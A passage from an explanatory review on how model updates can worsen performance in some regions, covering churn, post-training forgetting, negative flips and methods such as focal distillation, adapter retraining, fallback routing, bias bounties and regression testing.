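All of these studies use tasks chosen in advance, so they can miss a weakness that nobody thought to test for. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for weaknesses instead. A language model writes new questions, checks the correct answers with web searches or code, and explores further around those the target model gets wrong. The tool then groups the failures by subject and type of mistake.

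Over successive generations of GPT and Mistral models, the failures became less scattered and formed fewer, tighter groups, as we would expect if newer models were improving everywhere. Similarly, among 12 models from various developers, those with lower error rates had fewer groups of failures (a correlation of 0.86).

Some weaknesses persisted from one generation to the next. Others appeared as isolated groups in the more advanced models, such as failures on hyperfine splitting, the tiny differences between an atom's energy levels. The researchers take these groups as a sign that the remaining weaknesses are increasingly confined to specialist subjects. They may be right, but the tool writes different questions for each model, so the older versions may never have been asked the ones about hyperfine splitting. If they would have answered those questions correctly, the newer models got worse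 in this region. Running the older versions on the same questions would show whether that happened.

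## How training moves errors from one region to another

Gans's proof requires the larger model to retain all the knowledge in the smaller one, and no step in training guarantees this. A new model trained from scratch may share the old model's data but starts with none of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Training the old model further instead changes the same weights that hold its existing skills.

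### Retraining from a different random start

Training usually begins with random weights and goes through the data in random order, so two runs of the same recipe give different models. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) compares five copies of an image classifier that each classified about 76% of pictures correctly but often disagreed about individual pictures.

*Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defines churn as the share of cases on which two models give different predictions. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. At best, the new model corrects 1% of cases and introduces no new errors, so churn is 1%. At worst, it corrects 10% and introduces new errors on 9%, so churn is 19%. A developer would need to label only about 10 disagreements to confirm the improvement in the first case, but almost 1,000 in the second.

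Retraining changes a model much less than redrawing all the known points does in Gans's model, because both copies learn from the same data and agree on most cases. Churn also tends to average out over a region, so a whole region gets worse only if its flips have a common cause. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes one such cause. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently in use. For example, one copy might learn a rule that works everywhere, while another learns a shortcut that fails on a kind of case the test leaves out.

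*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreements among near-optimal models to estimate how much churn replacing a model will cause. A developer could therefore get some warning of churn before choosing a replacement.

### How much post-training forgets

After pre-training, developers usually post-train a model to follow instructions, reason or behave in certain ways. Losing old abilities during further training is called catastrophic forgetting, even when the loss is small. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measured this forgetting for almost 30 combinations of model and training method, using 12 multiple-choice benchmarks.

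They compare each model before and after a training stage. Items that go from right to wrong (negative flips) count as forgetting, and items that go from wrong to right (positive flips) count as gains, both measured as shares of all items.

They then correct for guessing. A model that guesses among k options gets one right for every k − 1 it gets wrong, so if its accuracy is a, lucky guesses make up about (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all items. The corrected measure of forgetting is

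negative flip rate − (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after),

or zero if that is negative. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with 10% of items forgotten and none gained. Lucky guesses made up 0.20/3, or 6.7%, of the items before training. Multiplying by the 30% error rate afterwards gives 2%, which leaves 8% as real forgetting. (Harmon and colleagues print "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

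The correction is probably too small. It assumes that the model is as likely to be right about the items it had guessed as about any others. But if it is still guessing on those items, it will miss three quarters of them. Those misses would make up 5% of all items, and real forgetting would be only 5%.

Losses of one or two percentage points mean little. INTELLECT-2 lost 1.3% of items and gained 1.4%, even though Harmon and colleagues think it barely differs from the model it started from.

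These are typical results for each stage:

| Training stage | Resulting model (billions of parameters) | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pre-training, on code | Qwen 2.5 Coder (32) | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| More pre-training, on mathematics | Qwen 2.5 Math (7) | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen 2.5 Instruct (32) | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Reasoning training, from a base model | QwQ (32) | 5.4% | 10.3% |
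| Reasoning training on little data, from an instruction-tuned model | LIMO (32) | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning training on much data about code, from an instruction-tuned model | Nemotron Code Reasoning (14) | 14.9% | 5.8% |

Harmon and colleagues conclude that forgetting is mostly low to moderate, well below what earlier research on training models in sequence would suggest. But the totals hide large differences between subjects. Qwen 2.5 Instruct and QwQ both started from the same 32-billion-parameter base model:

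| Subject | Instruct: forgotten | Instruct: gained | QwQ: forgotten | QwQ: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 3.7% | 7.5% | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Culture | 15.2% | 3.0% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| Logic | 4.6% | 9.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |
| Knowledge | 15.3% | 7.7% | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| Language | 8.6% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 9.7% |
| Liberal arts | 5.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics | 4.5% | 15.9% | 1.5% | 22.5% |
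| Science and technology | 4.4% | 9.5% | 2.2% | 13.8% |

After the correction for guessing, accuracy in mathematics was about 64% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 92% for QwQ. In culture it was 79%, 62% and 60%. This is reshuffling, because average performance rose while performance in culture clearly declined.

The "culture" region consists of only two tests, one about sports and one about recommending films. The base model also saw worked examples in its prompt, while the trained models did not. Removing those examples may have caused some of the apparent forgetting, and some of the gains may mean that training made existing knowledge easier to use. The change in prompt can't explain every loss, however. OpenThinker3, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, answered 23% of the culture questions correctly, compared with 45% for the instruction-tuned model it started from, and neither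 saw worked examples.

Harmon and colleagues also tried merging, which averages a model's weights from before and after training. It helped slightly in one case, but in another the merged model repeated words and often failed to reach an answer. They merged only two models at a time, while other researchers often merge eight or more.

### Changes in the data mixture

The breadth of the new training data seems to matter a lot. OpenThinker3 and the smaller of the Nemotron Code Reasoning models both started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct. OpenThinker3, trained on a mix of subjects, forgot 8.4% of items and gained 9.7%. The Nemotron model, trained on code, forgot 17.7% and gained 6.7%.

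Many of the Nemotron model's losses came from how it formatted its answers, which it sometimes put inside Python code, so a better prompt might recover much of the loss. The two models also differ in more than the breadth of their data, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence of the effect of breadth.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a toy model to explain why narrow data is risky. The model produces old behavior with probability β and new behavior with probability 1 − β, and training maximizes the probability of the training examples. If all the examples show new behavior, lowering β always makes them more probable, so training pushes β to zero. The model loses the old behavior even though nothing in the data showed that it was wrong.

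Mixing in old examples prevents this. If a share α of the examples is old, and the two behaviors don't overlap, training maximizes

α log β + (1 − α) log(1 − β),

which is highest at β = α. With 10% old examples, the old behavior keeps a probability of 10%. A real language model can do better because the prompt usually indicates which behavior to use, so the two compete mainly when it is ambiguous. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that replaying pre-training data greatly reduces forgetting in practice, in both base models and instruction-tuned ones.

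The quantization model implies that a changed mixture can also cause losses when the developer trains from scratch.

### Limited capacity and longer pre-training

A model has to fit new skills into the same weights as its old ones, so a small model should lose more than a large one. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models generally forget less, and the pattern is clearer if we measure forgetting as a share of what each model got right beforehand. By that measure, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 forgot about 17% after instruction tuning, and the 32-billion version about 9%. After further pre-training on code, the figures were 13% and 9%, though the two sizes forgot almost the same share of all items.

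Another possible explanation, besides limited capacity, is that larger models are more confident in their right answers. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* proves that two models are less likely to disagree about a case when both are confident.

More pre-training data can have the opposite effect from more parameters. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model from different points in its pre-training and trained each to follow instructions. Before this extra training, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) did better on every task they tested than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on a reasoning test, roughly level with a version pre-trained on only 1.5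 trillion.

Those versions came from one training run, in which the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as in amount of data. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by training much smaller models separately. When they added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights, the models that had trained longer lost more performance. Past a certain point, this growing sensitivity to noise outweighed the benefit of more data.

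The experiments did not show the problem in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, while the smaller model got worse after about 2,500 tokens per parameter. If this ratio sets the threshold, which nobody has established, the larger model would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, so the effect could matter for small commercial models.

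This result weakens the case for monotone improvement. Scaling improved the base model on every task tested, but most people use the post-trained version.

### Supervised training and rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and learns from their scores. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two by training models on one task and testing them on others, including mathematics and safety. These are their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in percentage points:

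| Task trained on | Supervised: gain | Supervised: average loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means a slight improvement. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current answers. Supervised training also did much less damage when they had the model write new examples at the start of each pass through the data.

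In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to say whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and measured how much it forgot about a separate task, recognizing clothes. The network answers by naming a digit, and any even digit counts as "even". Supervised training teaches it to name the particular digits in the labels, which may be far from its existing answers, while reinforcement learning rewards any correct digit, including those it was already likely to name. The less its answers had to change, the less it forgot. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

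In one study's language models, the size of the change in answers on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that this relationship doesn't always hold. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's internal circuits, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

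*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) disputes the size of the gap. It argues that supervised training causes much less forgetting than people think, and points out that several earlier studies used one fixed recipe or chose the learning rate only by performance on the new task. This objection applies less to Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs. Chen and colleagues did try a lower learning rate, which reduced both the forgetting and the gain.

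How much a model forgets also depends on the source of its training examples. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on answers written by a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in Google's Gemma 3 than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own answers were probably more similar to the training examples. On a science test outside its training tasks, the smaller Qwen model even scored higher after supervised training than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

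Harmon and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two methods in released models. Qwen 2.5 Math Instruct, which was trained with reinforcement learning, forgot 21.4% of items, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly. The laboratory results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can avoid forgetting, but not good evidence that a released model trained with it will do so.

Most of these experiments also reward answers that a computer can check. Training on human preferences can make some users worse off without any forgetting. Suppose users send the same message about a bad day, and 60% want advice while 40% want only to be heard. A model that gives advice half the time satisfies half of each group. Training it to please as many users as possible makes it always give advice, which raises overall satisfaction from 50% to 60% but lowers it to zero among users who want only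 to be heard. A larger model has the same problem, because the message doesn't reveal what the user wants. Something like this could have caused the sharp fall in GPT-5's restraint about giving advice, but checking would require OpenAI's training data.

### Changes around the model

Users can also get worse answers when the weights haven't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September of that year.

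One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

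Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. The third fault came from a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes left out the most probable word. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Changes to a model's software and settings can have similar effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 to a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. The instruction alone lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, though weeks of earlier internal testing had found no problem. Developers who called the models directly were unaffected.

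Compression changes the weights slightly and can reduce accuracy, as Kübler and colleagues found. Springer and colleagues' experiments with noise suggest that the reduction could be larger for models that trained longer.

In all these cases, the model got worse in some region for the user, but forgetting was not the cause. Anthropic could fix the faults by correcting its software, whereas restoring a forgotten skill may require more training. A developer can tell the two apart by running the same weights outside the affected system and checking whether the errors disappear.

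### Which causes come with scale

Scaling directly causes two of these problems. A larger model usually needs a new training run from a random start, which causes churn, and training a model of fixed size on more data can make it more fragile in post-training. But scaling also reduces some losses. Larger models forget a smaller share of what they have learned, and Cormier and colleagues prove that, for some simpler learning methods, an upper bound on churn halves when the training data quadruples.

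The other causes depend on choices the developer makes at each release: the data mixture, the example answers, the rewards, the learning rate, the default settings, the degree of compression and how requests reach the servers. A developer could in principle hold all of these fixed while making a model larger. But a larger model costs more to run, which gives the developer more reason to compress it or lower its default effort.

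## Ways to update a model without making existing uses worse

Ordinary training does nothing to ensure that a new version of a model is at least as good as the old one at every task, so a developer who wants this has to take extra steps. One approach is to train the new version to agree with the old one wherever the old one was right. The other is to keep the old version running and decide which version should handle each request.

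### Training the new version to keep old answers

In distillation, a model learns to imitate another model's outputs. Imitating the old version protects its right answers but also passes on its mistakes. Yan and colleagues reduce this problem with focal distillation, which adds a term to the usual training loss:

Σ [α + β · c(x)] · D(x).

Here D(x) is the distance between the two versions' outputs on item x, and c(x) is 1 if the old version classified the item correctly and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for a given distance is six times as large on items the old version classified correctly as on items it got wrong.

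They tested the method on ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-18 as the old network:

| New network | Error rate, ordinary training | Error rate, focal distillation | Negative flips (all images), ordinary | Negative flips (all images), focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained again | 30.3% | 30.6% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 26.3% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 23.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% |

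Focal distillation slightly raises the error rate. ResNet-50 corrected the old network's mistakes on 6.8% of images with it, compared with 9.3% without it. That loss of 2.5 percentage points exceeded the 2.0 points gained by keeping more of the old network's right answers. The method is therefore worthwhile only for users who mind a new mistake more than an old one.

Imitating the old network only on images it got right worked badly, leaving negative flips at 5.3% (with a slightly different distance measure). Imitating it equally on all images reduced them to 3.9%, and the weighted mixture reduced them to 2.4%. Yan and colleagues explain that the new network has to learn the old one's behavior from all the images to avoid flips.

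Focal distillation did little to help the one region that had clearly got worse, the 500 original categories in the test that added 500 more. Negative flips there fell from 8.1% to 7.1%, but the error rate rose from 23.7% to 24.1%, so a method can reduce flips without making a region any better.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with this case of added categories. It tries to preserve the margin between the correct category's score and the other categories' scores, because a slight change in the model can flip a prediction when that margin is small. But protecting the old categories can leave the model worse at the new ones, which would again move errors between regions.

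Xie and colleagues start from a stricter goal, which is to minimize the training loss subject to a negative flip rate of zero. They relax the zero to an upper limit, C, and then turn the limit into a penalty. Flips are all-or-nothing, so training can't reduce them gradually, and the penalty uses the distance between the two versions' predicted probabilities instead:

training loss + a × (distance from the old version − C).

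The constant a sets the strength of the penalty. Because a × C is the same for every model, C doesn't affect which model minimizes the total. The method therefore penalizes flips but doesn't cap them.

They compared this with an ensemble, in which five separately trained models vote on each answer. These are averages over seven language tasks, starting from the base version of BERT:

| Method | New base model: accuracy | New base model: negative flips (all items) | Large model: accuracy | Large model: negative flips (all items) |
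|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.1% | 4.3% | 86.1% | 4.6% |
| Distillation | 85.8% | 3.0% | 87.3% | 2.9% |
| Five-model vote | 85.4% | 1.9% | 86.7% | 3.6% |

Voting evens out the differences between individual training runs, which cause most of the flips when the architecture stays the same. Distillation worked better than voting for the move to a larger model, probably because it trains the new model directly to match the old one. Unlike focal distillation on images, it also raised average accuracy.

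Ensembles take a lot of compute to run. Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips to 1.7% by using 16 copies of ResNet-18 for each of the old and new versions, which raised the parameter count of each version from 12 million to 187 million. Adding more copies kept reducing negative flips even after the error rate had stopped falling.

### Methods for language models

Many companies adapt a general language model to their own task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. When the general model changes, they need a new adapter. Echterhoff and colleagues propose MUSCLE, which trains the new adapter in the usual way and then trains it further. In this second stage, the adapter learns to match the new version's probabilities wherever it predicts the next token correctly, and the old version's wherever it doesn't.

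| Update | Test | Negative flips (all items), ordinary | Negative flips (all items), MUSCLE | Change in accuracy from MUSCLE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | HellaSwag | 10.3% | 6.1% | +6.6 |
| Llama 1 to 2 | GSM8K | 8.5% | 7.6% | +3.6 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | HellaSwag | 3.1% | 3.3% | −0.2 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | GSM8K | 5.9% | 4.2% | +2.5 |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | GSM8K | 2.0% | 2.0% | −3.0 |

The best result, a 40% cut in negative flips for Llama on HellaSwag, partly reflects higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to get wrong what the old version got right. Relative to the number expected if the two versions' mistakes were independent, flips fell by about 21%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the adapter combined knowledge from both versions. That would also explain why MUSCLE helped least when the old version had little knowledge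 to add, as with Phi 1 in mathematics.

MUSCLE doesn't require running the old model after training, so it takes less compute to run than an ensemble. But it needs a new adapter for every task, and the paper does not test it on updates that change the model's vocabulary, such as Llama 2 to Llama 3.

In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar penalty to preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. The penalty applies only where the model seems to be getting worse, for example because a reward model scores its new answer below its original one. They tested it on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with two training algorithms and four datasets. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the penalty reduced negative flips in all eight cases and raised the share of answers that beat the original model's in six. In the best case, flips fell from 53.6%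 to 28.0%. On one dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, flips fell from 32.2% to 28.3%, but the winning share also fell, from 50.0% to 44.1%.

The language models in these two studies have at most 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial models. The developers of those models could apply such methods, but their customers usually can't, because distillation needs detailed probabilities from the old version and access to the new version's weights.

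It is easier to firmly limit how many correct answers an update loses if the update can change answers in only one way. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) adds a filter to a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, to catch questions where none of the listed answers fits. The filter estimates how likely it is that one of the listed answers fits, and if the estimate is too low, it replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". The model is not retrained and all its other answers stay the same, so a right answer can be lost only if the filter rejects it.

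Zhang set the cutoff on separate questions to keep the number of lost answers within a chosen limit, then tested the filter on 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones:

| Method | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Unanswerable questions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 54.6% |
| Filter, limit of zero | 0 | 0 | 61.9% |
| Filter, limit of 0.5% | 8 | 0 | 74.1% |
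| Filter, default cutoff | 298 | 0 | 92.2% |
| Retraining on unanswerable questions | 140 | 33 | 87.5% |

The model gains less of the new skill when the limit is stricter. The filter also can't correct a wrong answer to an answerable question, so this approach is better for adding a safeguard than for upgrading the model generally.

### Sending risky requests back to the old version

A user who keeps both versions gains most by knowing which one is better at each task. In August 2026 Sheng and Lu tested whether signals from the models could predict which correct answers an update would lose. They studied five updates: Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. The tests were multiple-choice exams (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) and programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP).

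The simplest signal is the new version's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Other signals compare the two versions. For example, likelihood drift measures how much more probability the new version assigns to its answer than the old version assigns to that same answer.

Sheng and Lu took questions the old version had answered correctly and measured how well each signal separated the answers the new version lost from those it kept. A signal's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen lost answer as riskier than a randomly chosen kept one, so guessing scores 0.5.

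| Test | Score for the new version's confidence, across the five updates | Updates where adding likelihood drift raised the score by at least 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82–0.85 | Not applicable |
| GPQA | 0.65–0.74 | Not applicable |
| GSM8K | 0.62–0.78 | 1 of 5 |
| MATH | 0.57–0.68 | 3 of 5 |
| HumanEval | 0.42–0.80 | 3 of 5 |
| MBPP | 0.62–0.79 | 4 of 5 |

No signal was best everywhere, and the best one varied between updates even on the same test. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that confidence works well on multiple-choice questions because the whole answer depends on one choice. They think comparing the versions over the whole answer adds information for programming because a long program can look fluent and probable throughout and still fail on one line. The programming results are the least certain, since each update lost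 only 10 to 40 answers per test.

These scores are higher than a user could expect in practice, because a user doesn't know in advance which questions the old version would get right. Across all MMLU-Pro questions, the score for confidence dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence is often a sign of a hard question that both versions get wrong, so sending it back to the old version doesn't help.

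Disagreement between the versions predicts lost answers better on MMLU-Pro, but the new version may disagree because it has corrected a mistake. In the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, corrections outnumbered losses. A user who took the old version's answer at every disagreement would just be using the old version, so a useful signal also has to show which version is right.

Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version:

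| Update and test | Lost answers recovered, comparing versions | Resulting change in accuracy (points) | Lost answers recovered, using confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | −0.3 | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 0.0 | 15.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | +1.8 | 0.0% |

Sending back a random 10% would recover about 10% of the lost answers. The signals usually did better, but only the Gemma case gave a clear net gain, and it was tiny. The gain was 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three of its 164 problems, because five lost answers were recovered and about two newly correct ones were lost. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a user who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

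Comparing versions also requires running both models on many requests and reading their internal probabilities, which commercial services often don't provide in enough detail. This kind of fallback is a proof of concept so far. Using test results to choose one version for a whole region is simpler and more reliable.

### A guarantee for named groups

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a method for updating a model, with a guarantee for groups of cases. In a bias bounty, a company pays outsiders to find groups on which its model performs poorly. Each proposal must include a rule that identifies the group and a replacement model that performs better on it.

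The algorithm checks the proposed group and replacement model on held-out data. It calculates the fall in overall error by multiplying the group's share of all cases by the fall in error within the group. If the fall in overall error is large enough, the replacement handles cases in that group and the existing model handles the rest.

Groups can overlap, so an update that helps one group can harm another. After each update, the algorithm checks whether any earlier version of the combined model did substantially better on a group from a previously accepted proposal. If so, it uses that version for the group and repeats the check.

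For example, a company sorts documents, of which 30% are English contracts, 10% are French contracts, 30% are other English documents and 30% are other French documents. The original model errs on 30% of each kind. A replacement model for contracts errs on 10% of them in either language. Later, someone proposes a replacement model for French documents that errs on 10% of the other French documents but 30% of the French contracts.

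| Group | Original error | After the contract update | After the French update | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts (40%) | 30% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| French documents (40%) | 30% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| All documents | 30% | 22% | 18% | 16% |

The French update passes because it cuts the error on French documents from 25% to 15%. But it also handles French contracts, which raises the error on contracts from 10% to 15%. The repair sends all contracts back to the earlier version. This lowers the error on both contracts and French documents, because French contracts belong to both groups.

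The process has to stop, because every accepted update or repair lowers overall error by at least a minimum amount, ε/2, and error can't fall below zero. There can be at most 2/ε changes. With high probability, the error of every accepted group then satisfies

current error ≤ lowest earlier error + ε/(group's share of all cases).

This gives small groups little protection. With ε = 0.02, the error on contracts could be up to 5 percentage points above its previous best. For a group that makes up 5% of documents, the error could be up to 40 points above its previous best.

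The formal guarantee also requires a lot of data. For ε = 0.02, up to 100 proposals and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 140 million labeled documents. More refined methods could cut this by a factor of about seven. The 140 million figure is a worst case that covers proposals of any complexity, and the algorithm worked with far less data in practice.

Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the algorithm on US census data with 11 demographic groups, starting from a deliberately simple model. Their largest dataset covered about 197,000 people in New York State, and they used a fifth of each dataset to check proposals. After a group entered the process, its error on the test data never rose, though the algorithm often had to make repairs to achieve this.

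The algorithm protects a group only after someone has named it. When it predicted incomes in Oregon, updates for young and middle-aged people noticeably raised the error for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, a group nobody had named yet. That group had only 552 of the 21,918 people in the dataset, so its error rate is uncertain.

The researchers also tried a simplified bounty with 83 students. One of the best teams made 15 successful proposals, which cut the overall error from 28.0% to 16.7%. The first two, for men and women, brought it down to 17.0%. Later proposals covered small groups such as estate agents and changed the overall error very little.

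A company could use the same procedure to introduce a new language model. It would start with the old version in every region and switch a region to the new one only after error there had fallen on held-out tasks. The company would need a reliable way to tell which region a request belongs to and whether an answer is right. The guarantee would be weaker than monotone improvement because it would cover only each region's average error, and it would hold only while the mix and nature of the requests stayed similar to the test data.

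### Pinned versions and retirement dates

Choosing between versions is possible only while the old one is available. OpenAI and Anthropic let developers pin a version by requesting a particular dated model instead of a name that points to the latest one. Pinning keeps the weights fixed, but changes to the provider's software can still affect the answers, as faults at Anthropic did in 2025.

Ordinary chat users have less control. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After complaints, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then withdrew it again in February 2026.

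A pinned version lasts until its retirement date, and the notice periods described earlier give developers only months to switch to another. Providers have a financial reason to retire models. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring an old model back, but the commitment doesn't guarantee customers continued access. Users of downloadable models can keep a copy and run it for as long as they are willing to pay for the computers.

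As the earlier two-region example showed, users who keep access to the old version no longer have risk as a reason to delay adopting the new one. They may still delay because switching takes effort or money, or because they hope for a better release. Keeping the old version also helps users who don't know what has improved, because they can run both versions on the same real tasks and use only the old version's answers until they trust the new one.

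### Tests before switching

Companies can also run regression tests, which check whether an update has broken anything that used to work. A cautious company should require evidence that any loss is below a tolerable limit, not just a test that found no loss.

Suppose the two versions are equally accurate in a region, but 15% of answers flip between right and wrong. Testing about 370 questions would give an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 5 points, at the usual 5% error level. Ruling out a loss of more than 2 points would take about 2,300 questions.

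Where even one kind of new mistake is unacceptable, the company can count negative flips directly. If it finds none in 300 representative tasks, it can be 95% confident that the negative flip rate over all such tasks is below about 1%.

US rules for medical devices formalize this kind of testing. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for an AI device. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

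In guidance finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks that the plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in the protocol in advance, so it can't choose a more favorable test after seeing the results. If an update fails the criteria, the manufacturer should not release it.

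Even this process can allow an update that makes a device worse for some patients. Suppose a plan requires the device to detect at least 90% of tumors in every age group. An update that lowered detection from 96% to 92% among younger patients would still pass. To prevent this, the plan would also have to compare the new version with the old one in each group and limit how much performance could fall.
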